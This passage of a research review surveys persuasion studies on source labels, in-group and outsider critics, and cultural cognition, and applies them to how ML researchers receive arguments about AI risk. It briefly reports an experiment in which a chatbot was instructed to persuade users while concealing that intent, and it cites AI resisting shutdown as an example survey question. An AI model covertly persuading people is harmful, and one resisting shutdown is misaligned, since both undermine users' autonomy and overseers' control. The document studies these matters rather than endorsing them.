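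This inference comes from a study in which people read about an answering machine, the XT-100, and that case differs from AI risk. The XT-100 description was ambiguous because it mixed good and bad arguments, whereas a forecast about AI can be ambiguous because nobody can test its premises yet. The participants also had no existing opinion of the XT-100. ML researchers usually have an opinion about AI risk, and it may affect how they read an ambiguous argument more than the author's name does. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, describes an experiment in which people preferred arguments that agreed with their existing beliefs. They also rated arguments from authority as worse than inconsistent ones. An ML researcher could therefore dismiss "Hinton says so" as a bad argument and still read an essay more generously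 because Hinton wrote it.

People who care about an issue can also judge cues more carefully. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which students learned of a poll, of either ten or 1,000 students, showing that 80% of their peers supported or opposed a new exam. Students whom the exam would affect gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others gave equal weight to whichever poll they saw. By the same logic, an ML researcher who takes the question seriously might care how many experts signed an open letter and how their names were collected.

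### Written by a human, an expert or an AI

Recent experiments on AI persuasion have produced a lot of new evidence about source labels. A language model can give thousands of people the same text or the same kind of conversation, so researchers can easily vary only the label. The table compares how much the content changed opinions with how much the label changed that effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a scale from 0 to 4, and the other studies used scales from 0 to 100.

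| Experiment | Change produced by the content | Difference made by the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 9.7 points | 1.0 more for a human expert than for an expert AI (not significant) |
| Boissin and colleagues | 10 points for conspiracy theories, 5 for other dubious beliefs | No significant difference between "expert" and "AI" |
| *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* | 7.9 points under the AI label, relative to a control group | 5.9 more under a human label |
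| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points | Almost none for "AI"; 6.8 less after disclosure of persuasive intent |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 1.20 points | 0.34 less after a warning of political bias |

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels hardly affected how much participants changed their minds. Both labels described the author as an expert, so the results show only that people listened to an expert AI about as much as to a human expert, not that they ignored expertise.

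*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people debated a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief with a chatbot that the researchers called either an AI or an expert. The label made no detectable difference, although only 45% of the "expert" group clearly wrote about their partner as a human.

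*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure. A chatbot, supposedly acting for a campaign, argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults. A prominent AI label had no effect, probably because nearly everyone had already realized they were talking to a chatbot. Other participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to conceal that it was doing so. This halved the change in opinion, to 6.3 points. Because these participants learned of the intent and the concealment together, the result doesn't show how people would respond to a campaigner who is open about her aims.

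Information about bias had a smaller effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT challenge 2,144 Americans on economic misconceptions, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. A strong warning that the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. Participants who got the warning also wrote more and argued more. They should have put in less effort if they had used the warning as a shortcut, so their response looks like the biased but effortful thinking that Chaiken described.

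In all five experiments, the content changed opinions more than the label did. But most of the messages were full of facts, and several research teams had deliberately picked topics on which people were open to persuasion. The label can matter far more when the arguments are poor. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 Americans a short introduction to logical fallacies, then asked them to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Sound comments scored about 3.8 under every label. Fallacious comments scored 2.40 with no label and 2.53 with an AI label, but 3.35 when participants believed a human had written them. The human label raised the fallacious comments' score about two thirds of the way to that of the sound ones.

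Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about the news, but their result suggests that a trusted source may do more to hide the flaws in a bad argument than to help a good one. If that applies to peers, ML researchers could be too lenient with a respected colleague's poor argument, whether he is arguing that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

Labels also matter more when there is no argument to examine. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. A photograph is evidence only if it came from a camera, so its origin is most of what a viewer needs to know. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* similarly gives no reasons, so even a careful reader has little to assess besides the signatures.

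Earlier research on AI labels had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. But Gallegos and colleagues cite research showing that how highly people rate a message does not necessarily match how much it persuades them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports studies by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made health messages less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect.

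### Objections to the two models

Petty and colleagues used the difference between strong and weak arguments to detect whether students were thinking about the content, since students who ignored it would have responded to both kinds alike. One objection is that "strong argument" comes close to meaning "argument that persuades", because the strong arguments were picked from a set that had mostly produced favourable thoughts in a pretest. That makes it unsurprising that they worked better, but the experiment didn't set out to discover what makes an argument good.

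That defence works for the exam experiment, but it limits how far the results apply to AI risk. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* found that the usual materials confound an argument's strength with its valence. Roughly, strength is how well the argument supports a claim, and valence is how attractive the claimed consequence is. Higher test scores are an attractive consequence. A well-supported argument that one's research could contribute to a catastrophe is strong but has an unattractive consequence, so experiments that vary strength and valence together can't predict how readers will respond to it.

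Another objection is that a 1983 finding did not clearly replicate. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that argument strength matters more to people who enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment at many universities in *Many Labs 3*, and FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records the outcome as mixed. Among 2,365 participants, strong arguments seemed more compelling than weak ones, by the equivalent of about 0.37 SD, but need for cognition made no reliable difference.

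Petty and Cacioppo responded that the replication had departed from the original in ways that mattered. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then tested a revised procedure and found the effect that the replication had missed. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tried the revised procedure on 1,219 people in nine places. They also found the effect, but it was much smaller, accounting for at most about 2.5% of the variation in attitudes. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one in *Many Labs 3*. The effect is therefore probably real, but weaker than the early research implied. Neither project tested source labels, so the claim that names matter less to people with a stake in the issue still needs a replication on this scale.

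Johnson and Eagly argue that three research traditions have defined "involvement", or having a stake in an issue, in different ways. A student who faces an exam next year has a reason to find out whether the exam is a good idea. An ML researcher has a similar reason to find out whether AI is dangerous, but also has a career and a reputation to protect. Chaiken and Ledgerwood accept that such commitments can make people think hard to defend a position, and can lead them to trust an expert who agrees with them and reject one who doesn't. Greater involvement would then make people think more without making them more open-minded.

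The most serious objection is that the models can explain almost any result. Petty and Cacioppo allow a single variable to serve as an argument or a cue, or to change how much and in what direction people think. In the COVID-19 experiment in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, the human label nearly doubled the effect, although the simplest reading of the models predicts that a label should matter little when the topic is personally relevant. The researchers suggest that people who care about a question use the source as additional evidence. That is plausible, but if the models allow this explanation, they can fit a large label effect among careful readers as easily as a small one.

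Defenders can reply that each role has different effects. A name that works as a shortcut should change people's opinions without changing their thoughts about the arguments, while one that biases thinking should change those thoughts, especially when the evidence is mixed. Chaiken and Maheswaran could tell the two apart because they had lists of their participants' thoughts, and DiGiuseppe and Robison had transcripts. An experiment that records only opinions before and after can show that a name mattered, but not whether readers skipped the argument or read it with a bias.

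## Speakers from inside and outside the group

Most of the source labels in the experiments so far described how expert, honest or biased an author was. A label can also identify the author as an in-group messenger, a speaker who belongs to the same social or professional group as the audience. Such a speaker may persuade people who have no special reason to think she knows more than anyone else. The evidence for this is strongest when the speaker criticises the group.

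### What a fellow member's opinion tells people

Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory in the 1970s. They argued that people get part of their identity from the groups they belong to, so they have a motive to think well of those groups and defend them. An ML researcher who is proud of her field has something to lose if the field turns out to be reckless, even if she has never been reckless herself.

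Turner's later self-categorisation theory explains how membership affects beliefs. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the situation determines which one a person has in mind. A researcher thinks of herself as a member of her field at a conference, but probably not at her child's school. When she thinks of herself this way, she expects to agree with other members about matters that concern them all, because they have similar training and are looking at the same thing. Their agreement makes her more confident that she is right. If they disagree, she has to explain why, and one possible reason is that she is wrong. She has less need to explain an outsider's disagreement, because she didn't expect to agree with him.

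A scientist who hears a colleague say that AI could cause a catastrophe gets evidence about AI, which an outsider could also provide. She also learns that someone like her can believe this and still belong to the field.

However, people outside the group can also influence preferences. In one experiment, all participants heard that an action was popular among people they identified with, and some also heard that it was unpopular among people they did not identify with, such as supporters of another party. According to self-categorisation theory, the outsiders' disapproval should not have made the action less attractive. But participants who heard about it liked the action less, as if they cared what the outsiders thought.

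### Group membership and the quality of the argument

Chaiken's model treats trust in one's own group as a mental shortcut. Mackie, Worth and Asuncion (1990), in *Processing of Persuasive In-Group Messages*, found that hearing from a member of one's own group can also lead people to weigh the arguments. They gave students a strong or a weak message from either a member of their own group or an outsider. When the issue was relevant to the group, the insider persuaded students only with the strong message. When it was not, students accepted the insider's position even if the arguments were poor. The outsider's message had no effect in either case, whether it was strong or weak.

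On issues that concern a group, its members seem to consider an argument carefully when the speaker belongs to the group, which helps her only if the argument is good. AI risk plainly concerns ML researchers. But in the exam experiment, a high school class persuaded students with strong arguments, so students don't always ignore outsiders on issues that affect them.

*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) found a much cruder effect of group membership. Cohen showed liberal and conservative students a welfare policy that was either generous (about $800 a month for a family with one child) or strict ($250 a month). Among students who weren't told the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. Cohen told other students that most Democrats in Congress supported the policy and most Republicans opposed it, or the reverse. These students mostly followed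 their party, so liberals supported a strict policy if Democrats did, and conservatives supported a generous one if Republicans did.

This happened even when students thought hard about the policy. Their party's position changed how they understood the policy, including what they assumed about its facts and moral meaning. They denied that their party had influenced them, but they expected other people, especially their opponents, to be influenced by their own parties. If ML researchers are similar, asking them why they reject an AI risk claim won't reveal how much their colleagues' opinions influenced them.

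*Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) directly tested whether arguments become useless once a group has taken a position, as Cohen's results seem to suggest. Its 4,531 American participants gave opinions on some of 24 policy issues. Some participants read a message with arguments and evidence, some learned that their own party's leader (Donald Trump or Joe Biden) opposed the message's position, and some got both. The leaders influenced opinions, often more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive with the leader's opposition as without it.

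People seem to have added the leader's influence to the argument's. Suppose a leader's opposition lowers support for a policy by ten points and an argument for the policy raises it by five. Support among people who see both falls by five points, so the argument appears to have failed even though it had its full effect. Likewise, an ML researcher whose admired colleagues all dismiss AI risk might respond as much as anyone else to an argument that the risk is serious, and still end up sceptical.

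Tappin and colleagues used many more issues and messages than Cohen, so their result is the better guide to whether group loyalty stops people from responding to arguments. However, it does not settle how people treat an outsider's argument, because the opposing influence in their experiment was a leader's position, not the identity of the person making the argument.

### The intergroup sensitivity effect

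ML researchers may hear a claim about AI risk as criticism of their group, since they build the technology. Psychologists have found that people receive criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a member, which is called the intergroup sensitivity effect.

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, gave Australians a script in which an Australian or a foreigner made negative or positive comments about Australia. Participants tolerated the Australian's criticism surprisingly well but reacted defensively to the foreigner's. A second experiment found the same among university students who read comments about university students. In a third, participants considered criticism from members of their own group more legitimate and constructive, which seemed to explain why they took it better.

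This difference didn't appear with praise of the group, which people liked as much from outsiders as from members. The difference therefore can't come simply from disliking foreigners or assuming that they know nothing.

People can disagree much more strongly with criticism of their group when it comes from an outsider. A news release from the University of Queensland, *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), describes a study in which Australians read an interview with someone who called them racist, intolerant and uncultured. When the critic was Australian, 5% of participants strongly disagreed and most agreed. When the critic was English, half strongly disagreed and few agreed. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* reports the same effect among African American, European American and Latinx students, and again in a non-student sample.

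### Outsiders who know the group well

The nearest evidence on whether learning machine learning would help an outsider get ML researchers to listen comes from Hornsey and Imani (2004), *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, the research behind the Queensland news release. Two of the three experiments varied how much experience the foreign critic had of Australia. Foreigners who had lived and worked there for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there.

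Hornsey and Imani also asked participants about the critics' motives and experience. Perceived motives explained the gap between Australian and foreign critics, but perceived experience did not. Participants assumed that Australian critics wanted the country to improve and suspected foreign critics of wanting to do harm. Foreigners who prove that they know the country therefore don't address the suspicion about their motives. The third experiment found that a lack of experience could hurt an Australian critic, so belonging to the group doesn't guarantee an advantage.

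Better arguments don't seem to help outsiders much either. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, varied the quality of the argument and found that it affected how people responded to critics from their own group but not to outside critics. Mackie and colleagues had found the same pattern for issues relevant to the group.

Learning machine learning may still help a philosopher persuade ML researchers. The experiments varied experience while holding membership fixed, but technical work can change both. Somebody who publishes at ML conferences for ten years becomes an ML researcher, whatever she studied first, while a foreigner can remain a foreigner to most Australians even after ten years in Sydney. A speaker's knowledge also matters more for some claims than for others. Australians don't need an expert to tell them whether their neighbours are racist, but an engineer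 may well want to know whether a critic understands how models are trained.

Audiences can also define their group more broadly. In a recent experiment on climate policy, Americans and Europeans rejected criticism of the West from a Chinese commenter, but each group accepted it as readily from the other as from its own members. ML researchers who think of themselves as computer scientists, or simply as scientists, might be more receptive to a statistician or a safety researcher.

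The subject of the criticism also matters. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, asked people to recall being criticised at work, either for their competence or for their morality, such as being accused of dishonesty. In two studies, people who recalled criticism of their competence thought better of the critic, felt more motivated to improve and more often said they had changed their behaviour. This held for critics from inside and outside their group. Scientists might therefore respond better to "you don't yet know how to make these systems safe" than to "you are endangering everyone". However, recalled incidents differ in many ways, and the studies looked at criticism of individuals, who can change their own behaviour more easily than their field's.

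### Group loyalty or a rule about criticism?

Social identity theory suggests that the intergroup sensitivity effect occurs because people defend their own group against attack. If that were the whole explanation, people outside the criticised group would not care whether the critic belonged to it.

Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006), in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, showed British participants criticisms of Australians. The participants had no obvious stake in Australia's reputation, but they still responded better when the critic was Australian. As in Hornsey and Imani's experiments, the critic's perceived motives affected the response, but his experience of the country did not. Participants in a further study said it was more acceptable to criticise one's own group than somebody else's. Sutton and colleagues attributed the difference to a social convention.

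People may endorse a convention but disregard it when their own group benefits. Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, tested this during the European refugee crisis. Dutch participants read about a man who had put up a poster saying either "The Dutch are the problem" or "Refugees are the problem". In the first study (808 participants), the man had either a Dutch name (Johan Kok) or a Middle Eastern one (Yusuf Hamdi). In the third (369 participants), he was either ethnically Dutch or a former refugee. The table shows how much participants agreed with him, on a scale from 1 to 7.

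| Study and critic | Poster blames the Dutch | Poster blames refugees |
|---|---|---|
| First study, Dutch name | 3.75 | 2.96 |
| First study, Middle Eastern name | 2.92 | 3.21 |
| Third study, ethnic Dutch | 3.47 | 2.98 |
| Third study, former refugee | 2.75 | 3.35 |

Participants preferred whichever man criticised his own group, even when that meant siding with a former refugee against a Dutchman. If they had simply favoured their own group, they would have agreed more with the Dutch critic whichever group he blamed. The advantage of internal over external critics was 0.36 SD in the first study, 0.26 SD in the second and 0.35 SD in the third, and it did not depend on how strongly participants felt Dutch. Loyalty may still have played some part in the first study, where conservative participants responded better to the Dutch critic than to the Middle Eastern one.

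Participants also thought that internal critics were more constructive and better informed. Together, these two judgments statistically accounted for the whole difference in agreement in both studies that measured them. Perceived expertise accounted for part of the difference, unlike in Hornsey and Imani's results. But people may call a poster's author well informed because they already agree with the poster, so the analysis can't show whether the agreement or the judgment came first.

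Another explanation for the preference for internal critics involves neither loyalty nor a convention. People who blame their own group speak against their own interest, so a bystander who only wanted to know the truth might prefer them too.

Lukas Thürmer and Sean McCrea tried to separate the explanations with larger experiments. They argued that people might complain about outside critics because of a convention, but would give something up to punish them only if their own identity was at stake. A preregistered experiment in their paper *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (2021) contradicted this prediction. The intergroup sensitivity effect appeared in both self-reports and behaviour, but it was larger among bystanders than among members of the criticised group.

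McCrea, Erion and Thürmer (2021), in *Why punish critical outgroup commenters?*, found the same in a registered experiment with more than 800 people. Participants also punished critics who would never find out. Such punishment is unlikely to teach critics to behave better, so the researchers interpreted it as retribution.

The two experiments appear to be the registered reports, with 1,459 and 828 participants, that Thürmer and McCrea (2022) describe in *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution*. Participants in the first were more sensitive to criticism of another group than to criticism of their own, whereas those in the second reacted worse to criticism of their own group, wherever it came from. Both results support a general norm against criticising other groups, but how much loyalty adds to it remains unclear.

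If a norm against criticising other fields is responsible, an outsider who criticises ML researchers may meet resistance from everyone listening. Even a journalist or civil servant with no attachment to machine learning could think that a philosopher should not attack another field, and could feel this more strongly than the researchers do.

### What people do to outside critics

Most of the early research relied on what people said about critics. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness* (Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, 2019), 118 University of Wyoming students had five minutes to respond to a comment and then solve as many anagrams as they could, so defending the group left less time for the anagrams. The comment said that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity, and came from either another Wyoming student or a student at a rival university in Colorado.

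Students spent an average of 129 seconds answering the rival and 90 seconds answering the fellow student. They then solved 3.7 anagrams after the rival's comment and 5.2 after the fellow student's. Yet they disagreed with the comment equally, whoever made it. Part of the extra effort went into attacking the critic: 21% of students attacked the rival, and 3% attacked the fellow student.

The effect weakened when other work became more attractive. In the third experiment, each anagram earned a ticket in a lottery for a $30 gift card. Students spent about the same time on both critics, and the difference in anagrams (4.0 against 5.0) was no longer statistically significant. In two later experiments, students spent less time on rebuttals if they first had a chance to affirm something good about their group. Norm enforcement alone is hard to reconcile with this result, so the desire to protect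 the group probably matters too, at least for this kind of behaviour.

People will also spend money to punish critics from outside their group. *Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2018) reports five experiments with 787 participants in total. Participants paid to punish critics, excluded them from a pool of future research subjects and turned down their offers in a bargaining game, and they did these things more to outsiders than to members of their own group. In one experiment, as Thürmer explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants could deny a critic a bonus only by giving up some of their own money. FORRT records one successful replication, but it is the 2021 experiment by the same two researchers, so independent confirmation of the behavioural results would be useful.

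The Wyoming students engaged most with the critic they were least willing to tolerate, so an outsider who gets a long reply from an ML researcher can't assume the researcher is interested.

Studies conflict on whether outside criticism changes what people intend to do. Thürmer and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to act on criticism from outsiders. But Rabinovich and Morton found that outside critics did more than inside critics to make people intend to behave in environmentally friendly ways, especially if the critics blamed the group's values. People who cared about their group seem to have worried about how it looked to others. Researchers who resent an accusation can likewise want to disprove it by behaving better.

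### Members who dissent

A speaker from inside the group who brings an unpopular message could face a different problem. In the "black sheep effect", people judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider, because a member's behaviour reflects on the rest of the group. By this logic, ML researchers might resent a colleague who warned of catastrophe more than a philosopher who gave the same warning.

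The early experiments were small, some with fewer than 20 people per group. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) combined six larger experiments from France and the United States, with 1,132 participants. In three of them, Americans read about a fight that either American or foreign fans had started at the 2016 Olympics. In the others, French participants judged someone who had made homophobic remarks or admitted that he never changed his mind. This person was either a member of their own group or an outsider, such as a Belgian or, for student participants, a 50-year-old.

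On average, participants judged members and outsiders about equally. The difference was −0.01 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06, so any average effect in either direction is probably small. However, the experiments were not preregistered, and they did not test the other half of the black sheep effect, in which people judge good members more favourably than good outsiders.

They were also about bad behaviour and unpleasant opinions, and starting a fight is very different from arguing that one's field is dangerous. The experiments on group criticism are closer to the case of AI risk, and they usually found that a dissenting member was received better than an outsider. Neither line of research gives much reason to expect that scientists would treat a peer worse than an outsider who said the same thing.

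However, Adelman and Dasgupta (2018), in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, found in three experiments that a peer's advantage disappeared when people felt that their group was under threat. ML researchers who expect hostile regulation or public anger may therefore be less open to a colleague's criticism at the same time as outsiders are pressing the point. In other experiments, people resented members who criticised the group in front of outsiders more than those who did so in-house. A researcher who raises her concerns at a workshop could get a friendlier hearing than one who raises them in a newspaper.

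The member's record and standing also matter. Tarrant and Campbell found in *Responses to within‐group criticism* that people reacted worse to critics who had previously broken the group's norms. Adelman and Verkuyten cite an earlier experiment in which critics with only a weak connection to their group lost all of their advantage. A researcher who leaves the field to campaign full time on AI risk could gradually come to be seen as an outsider, even if she keeps all her technical knowledge.

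### Opinion leaders among doctors

The best evidence on whether in-group messengers change what professionals do comes from medicine. Doctors often fail to follow recommended practice, so researchers have tried recruiting "local opinion leaders" to promote it. These are doctors or nurses whom their colleagues name as influential.

Lomas and colleagues (1991) tested this in *Opinion Leaders vs Audit and Feedback to Implement Practice Guidelines*. A Canadian guideline encouraged doctors to offer a vaginal birth to women who had previously had a caesarean. Some hospitals in Ontario had a local opinion leader who promoted the guideline, others reviewed doctors' records and gave the doctors feedback, and the rest only received the guideline. After two years, feedback made no difference. In hospitals with an opinion leader, the rate of vaginal births among these women was 85% higher than in hospitals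 that only received the guideline.

Most results are more modest. In *Local Opinion Leaders*, Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) reviewed 24 randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In the typical trial, opinion leaders, alone or alongside other measures, raised compliance with recommended practice by about 11 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3.5 to 14.6 points. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reach ML researchers through their colleagues, because few of the psychology experiments measured anything as consequential as how doctors treat patients.

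But the opinion leaders were promoting practices that their profession had already endorsed. Doctors who ignored a guideline often had no objection to it and just hadn't changed their habits, while many ML researchers think the case for catastrophic risk is wrong. The trials also generally compared having an opinion leader with having none, not with having an equally able outsider give the same advice, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the leader's membership of the group. Because colleagues had picked the leaders for their influence, an ordinary member of the profession would probably have achieved less.

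## How people protect beliefs tied to their group

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed the speaker and measured how people's opinions changed. Dan Kahan asked what happens when people already know which opinion their group expects of them. He argues that they use the speaker's conclusion to decide whether the speaker is an expert. In his theory of cultural cognition, people's perceptions of risk follow the values of their cultural group because of identity-protective cognition.

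### How a belief becomes a badge

Most factual beliefs don't show which group a person belongs to. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, point out that Americans don't divide into political camps over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections, or over radiation from mobile phones. Americans do divide over climate change, so someone who says that humans are warming the planet also signals her membership in a political group and gives listeners a fair idea of how she votes.

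People who reject a belief that marks membership in their group risk damaging their relationships within it. A rancher in a conservative town who starts to believe in man-made climate change gains little by being right, because nothing he does as a voter or consumer will noticeably change the climate. But his neighbours may stop trusting him, and some may stop buying his cattle, so he is personally better off sharing their opinion.

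According to Kahan and colleagues, people in this position interpret evidence in the way that keeps them in good standing. The rancher will accept a study that casts doubt on climate models and look for mistakes in one that supports them. He may do this sincerely, without noticing. He can work out which conclusion is safe without knowing any science, because anyone with ordinary social skills can tell what their friends think. Kahan and colleagues consider this rational for the individual, although a society where everyone does it will be slow to agree on facts that affect them all.

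Kahan (2010) writes in *Fixing the Communications Failures* that people find it disconcerting to believe that behaviour they admire is bad for society, since accepting this could come between them and their peers. Many ML researchers presumably think building more capable systems is a good way to spend their lives. Someone who makes a claim about AI risk is asking them to consider that this work may be dangerous.

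When people reject a scientific claim because of their group identity, outsiders can easily mistake this for ignorance. Polls regularly find that about 45% of Americans reject human evolution, and commentators blame the schools. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan compared people's answers to a question about human evolution with their scores on a broader test of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Among people with average scores, the chance of agreeing that humans developed from earlier species was about 80% for the less religious and 30% for the more religious. Religious people with the highest scores were no more likely to agree than those with average scores. But when the question began with "According to the theory of evolution", the gap between the more and less religious disappeared. The religious participants knew what the theory says, but under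 the original wording they had to choose between showing that knowledge and standing by their faith.

The same technique could work on ML researchers. Asking whether they believe an advanced AI system might resist being shut down could partly measure which camp they belong to, while asking why some researchers expect this would measure whether they know the argument. If sceptics explained the argument as well as believers did, ignorance of it could not account for the disagreement.

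### Two scales for measuring values

Kahan took his cultural groups from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who classified people's ideas of a good society along two dimensions. He and his colleagues measure them with a survey:

- Hierarchy against egalitarianism is about whether people's rights, duties and authority should depend on fixed characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and class. One of its 12 statements blames many social problems on the decline of the family in which the man works and the woman stays at home.
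- Individualism against communitarianism is about whether people should look after themselves, without interference or help, or whether the community is responsible for everyone's welfare. One of its 18 statements is that society works best when it leaves people responsible for their own lives.

The most important comparison in Kahan's experiments is between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. He expects hierarchical individualists to dismiss environmental and technological risks, because taking them seriously would justify restrictions on business and reflect badly on the people in charge. He expects egalitarian communitarians to believe in the same risks easily, because they already associate business with selfishness and inequality.

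Cultural cognition does not depend on these scales. In the 2017 paper, Kahan and colleagues instead used party and ideology to indicate which groups people belong to. A study of ML researchers would probably need its own measure, since their disagreements about AI risk may not follow either scale.

### The same scientist with a different conclusion

*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) most clearly demonstrates that people judge experts by their conclusions. The researchers described fictional scientists to 1,500 American adults. Each scientist had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants imagined that a friend planned to read a book by the scientist before making up his mind about an issue. They read an excerpt, then said whether they considered the scientist a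 trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

The researchers varied only the scientist's position. When the climate scientist wrote that humans were dangerously warming the planet, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he wrote that the evidence was inconclusive, hierarchical individualists were more willing than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. The same happened with experts on nuclear waste and concealed handguns, although the groups differed less over nuclear waste.

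This reverses the order that Hovland and Weiss assumed, in which readers already trust or distrust a source and believe its message accordingly. Kahan's participants couldn't have had an opinion of a scientist who didn't exist, and his credentials stayed the same. Only his conclusion could explain why one group was readier to see an expert. (It can be reasonable to doubt a scientist who contradicts what one has good grounds to believe, so the pattern alone doesn't prove bias.)

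Judging experts in this way can distort people's idea of what most scientists believe. Suppose a man hears eight climate scientists warn of danger and four express doubt. If he accepts only two of the eight as real experts, but all four of the doubters, he will sincerely report that most experts have doubts. In the same paper, Kahan and colleagues found that people's beliefs about what most scientists think followed their cultural values.

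ML researchers could tally their colleagues' opinions in the same way. If a famous researcher warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, those who disagreed might decide that he had lost touch with the field and stop seeing him as credible. Being a peer would then help him mainly with people who already found the warning plausible.

If people dismiss the experts they disagree with, publicising a scientific consensus should divide them further. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden (2017) argues that this prediction has largely failed, though he was defending his own research on consensus messages against Kahan's criticism. Both could be partly right if people give unwelcome experts less weight without dismissing them, because news of a consensus would then still shift their opinions a little towards it.

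### Changing the advocates' values

Kahan's group also tested whether it matters who makes an unwelcome argument. They used a dispute over the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. US health officials had recommended the vaccine for all girls aged 11 or 12, but nearly every state that considered making it compulsory for schoolgirls rejected the idea.

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) questioned 1,538 American adults. One group gave their opinions without reading any arguments. A second group first read an argument for universal vaccination and one against it, both from unnamed policy experts.

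The remaining 1,032 people read the same two arguments, each shown beside a photograph of a fictional professor and a list of his books. One professor had written "The War on American Manhood" and "Why Big Government Doesn't Work". Another had written "Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia". The researchers had checked beforehand that people inferred the intended values from these details. They made all the professors white men so that differences in race or sex would not affect the results, and they randomly assigned the arguments to the professors.

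The table shows how typical members of the two groups rated the vaccine's risks relative to its benefits, on a scale from 1 to 4. The advocates were "as expected" when someone who shared the participants' values made the argument the participants were inclined to accept, and someone with opposite values made the other argument.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
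|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named advocate | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Both arguments, advocates as expected | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both arguments, advocates swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, advocates equally close in values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The two groups disagreed more after hearing balanced arguments, and the gap was even wider when each argument came from the kind of advocate people expected to make it. But the groups nearly agreed when people heard the unwelcome argument from someone who shared their values and the welcome one from someone who did not.

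These figures come from a statistical model and show the most extreme pairings of advocates. The participants' values and their closeness to the advocates together explained only about 7% of the variation in opinion. The participants who saw advocates also answered the questions four months later than the others, so comparisons among the last three rows are more reliable than comparisons with the first two. Values affected how people responded to the arguments, but the arguments mattered too. The unattributed arguments made people in general about half a point more worried, slightly more than the 0.41 points by which they widened the gap.

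Kahan and colleagues warn campaigners against recruiting advocates whom the other side doesn't expect, because people who suspect manipulation may become more sure that the argument is weak. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls, which looked like a sign that opposition on the right was softening. Then it came out that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his campaign, and the legislature overturned the order. Kahan and colleagues would rather have people with varied values argue sincerely on both sides. For AI risk, that would mean letting ML researchers hear from both worried and unworried peers, without staging the debate.

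People's reaction to evidence of a danger may also depend on the remedy they associate with it. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, showed Americans and English people the same evidence on climate change. Some had first read about geoengineering (large technological interventions in the climate), and others about stricter limits on emissions. People with opposing values disagreed less about whether the evidence was valid if they had read about geoengineering. ML researchers might likewise judge evidence of danger more favorably when it comes with a call for new research than when it comes with a call to ban their own work.

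### A skin cream and a gun ban

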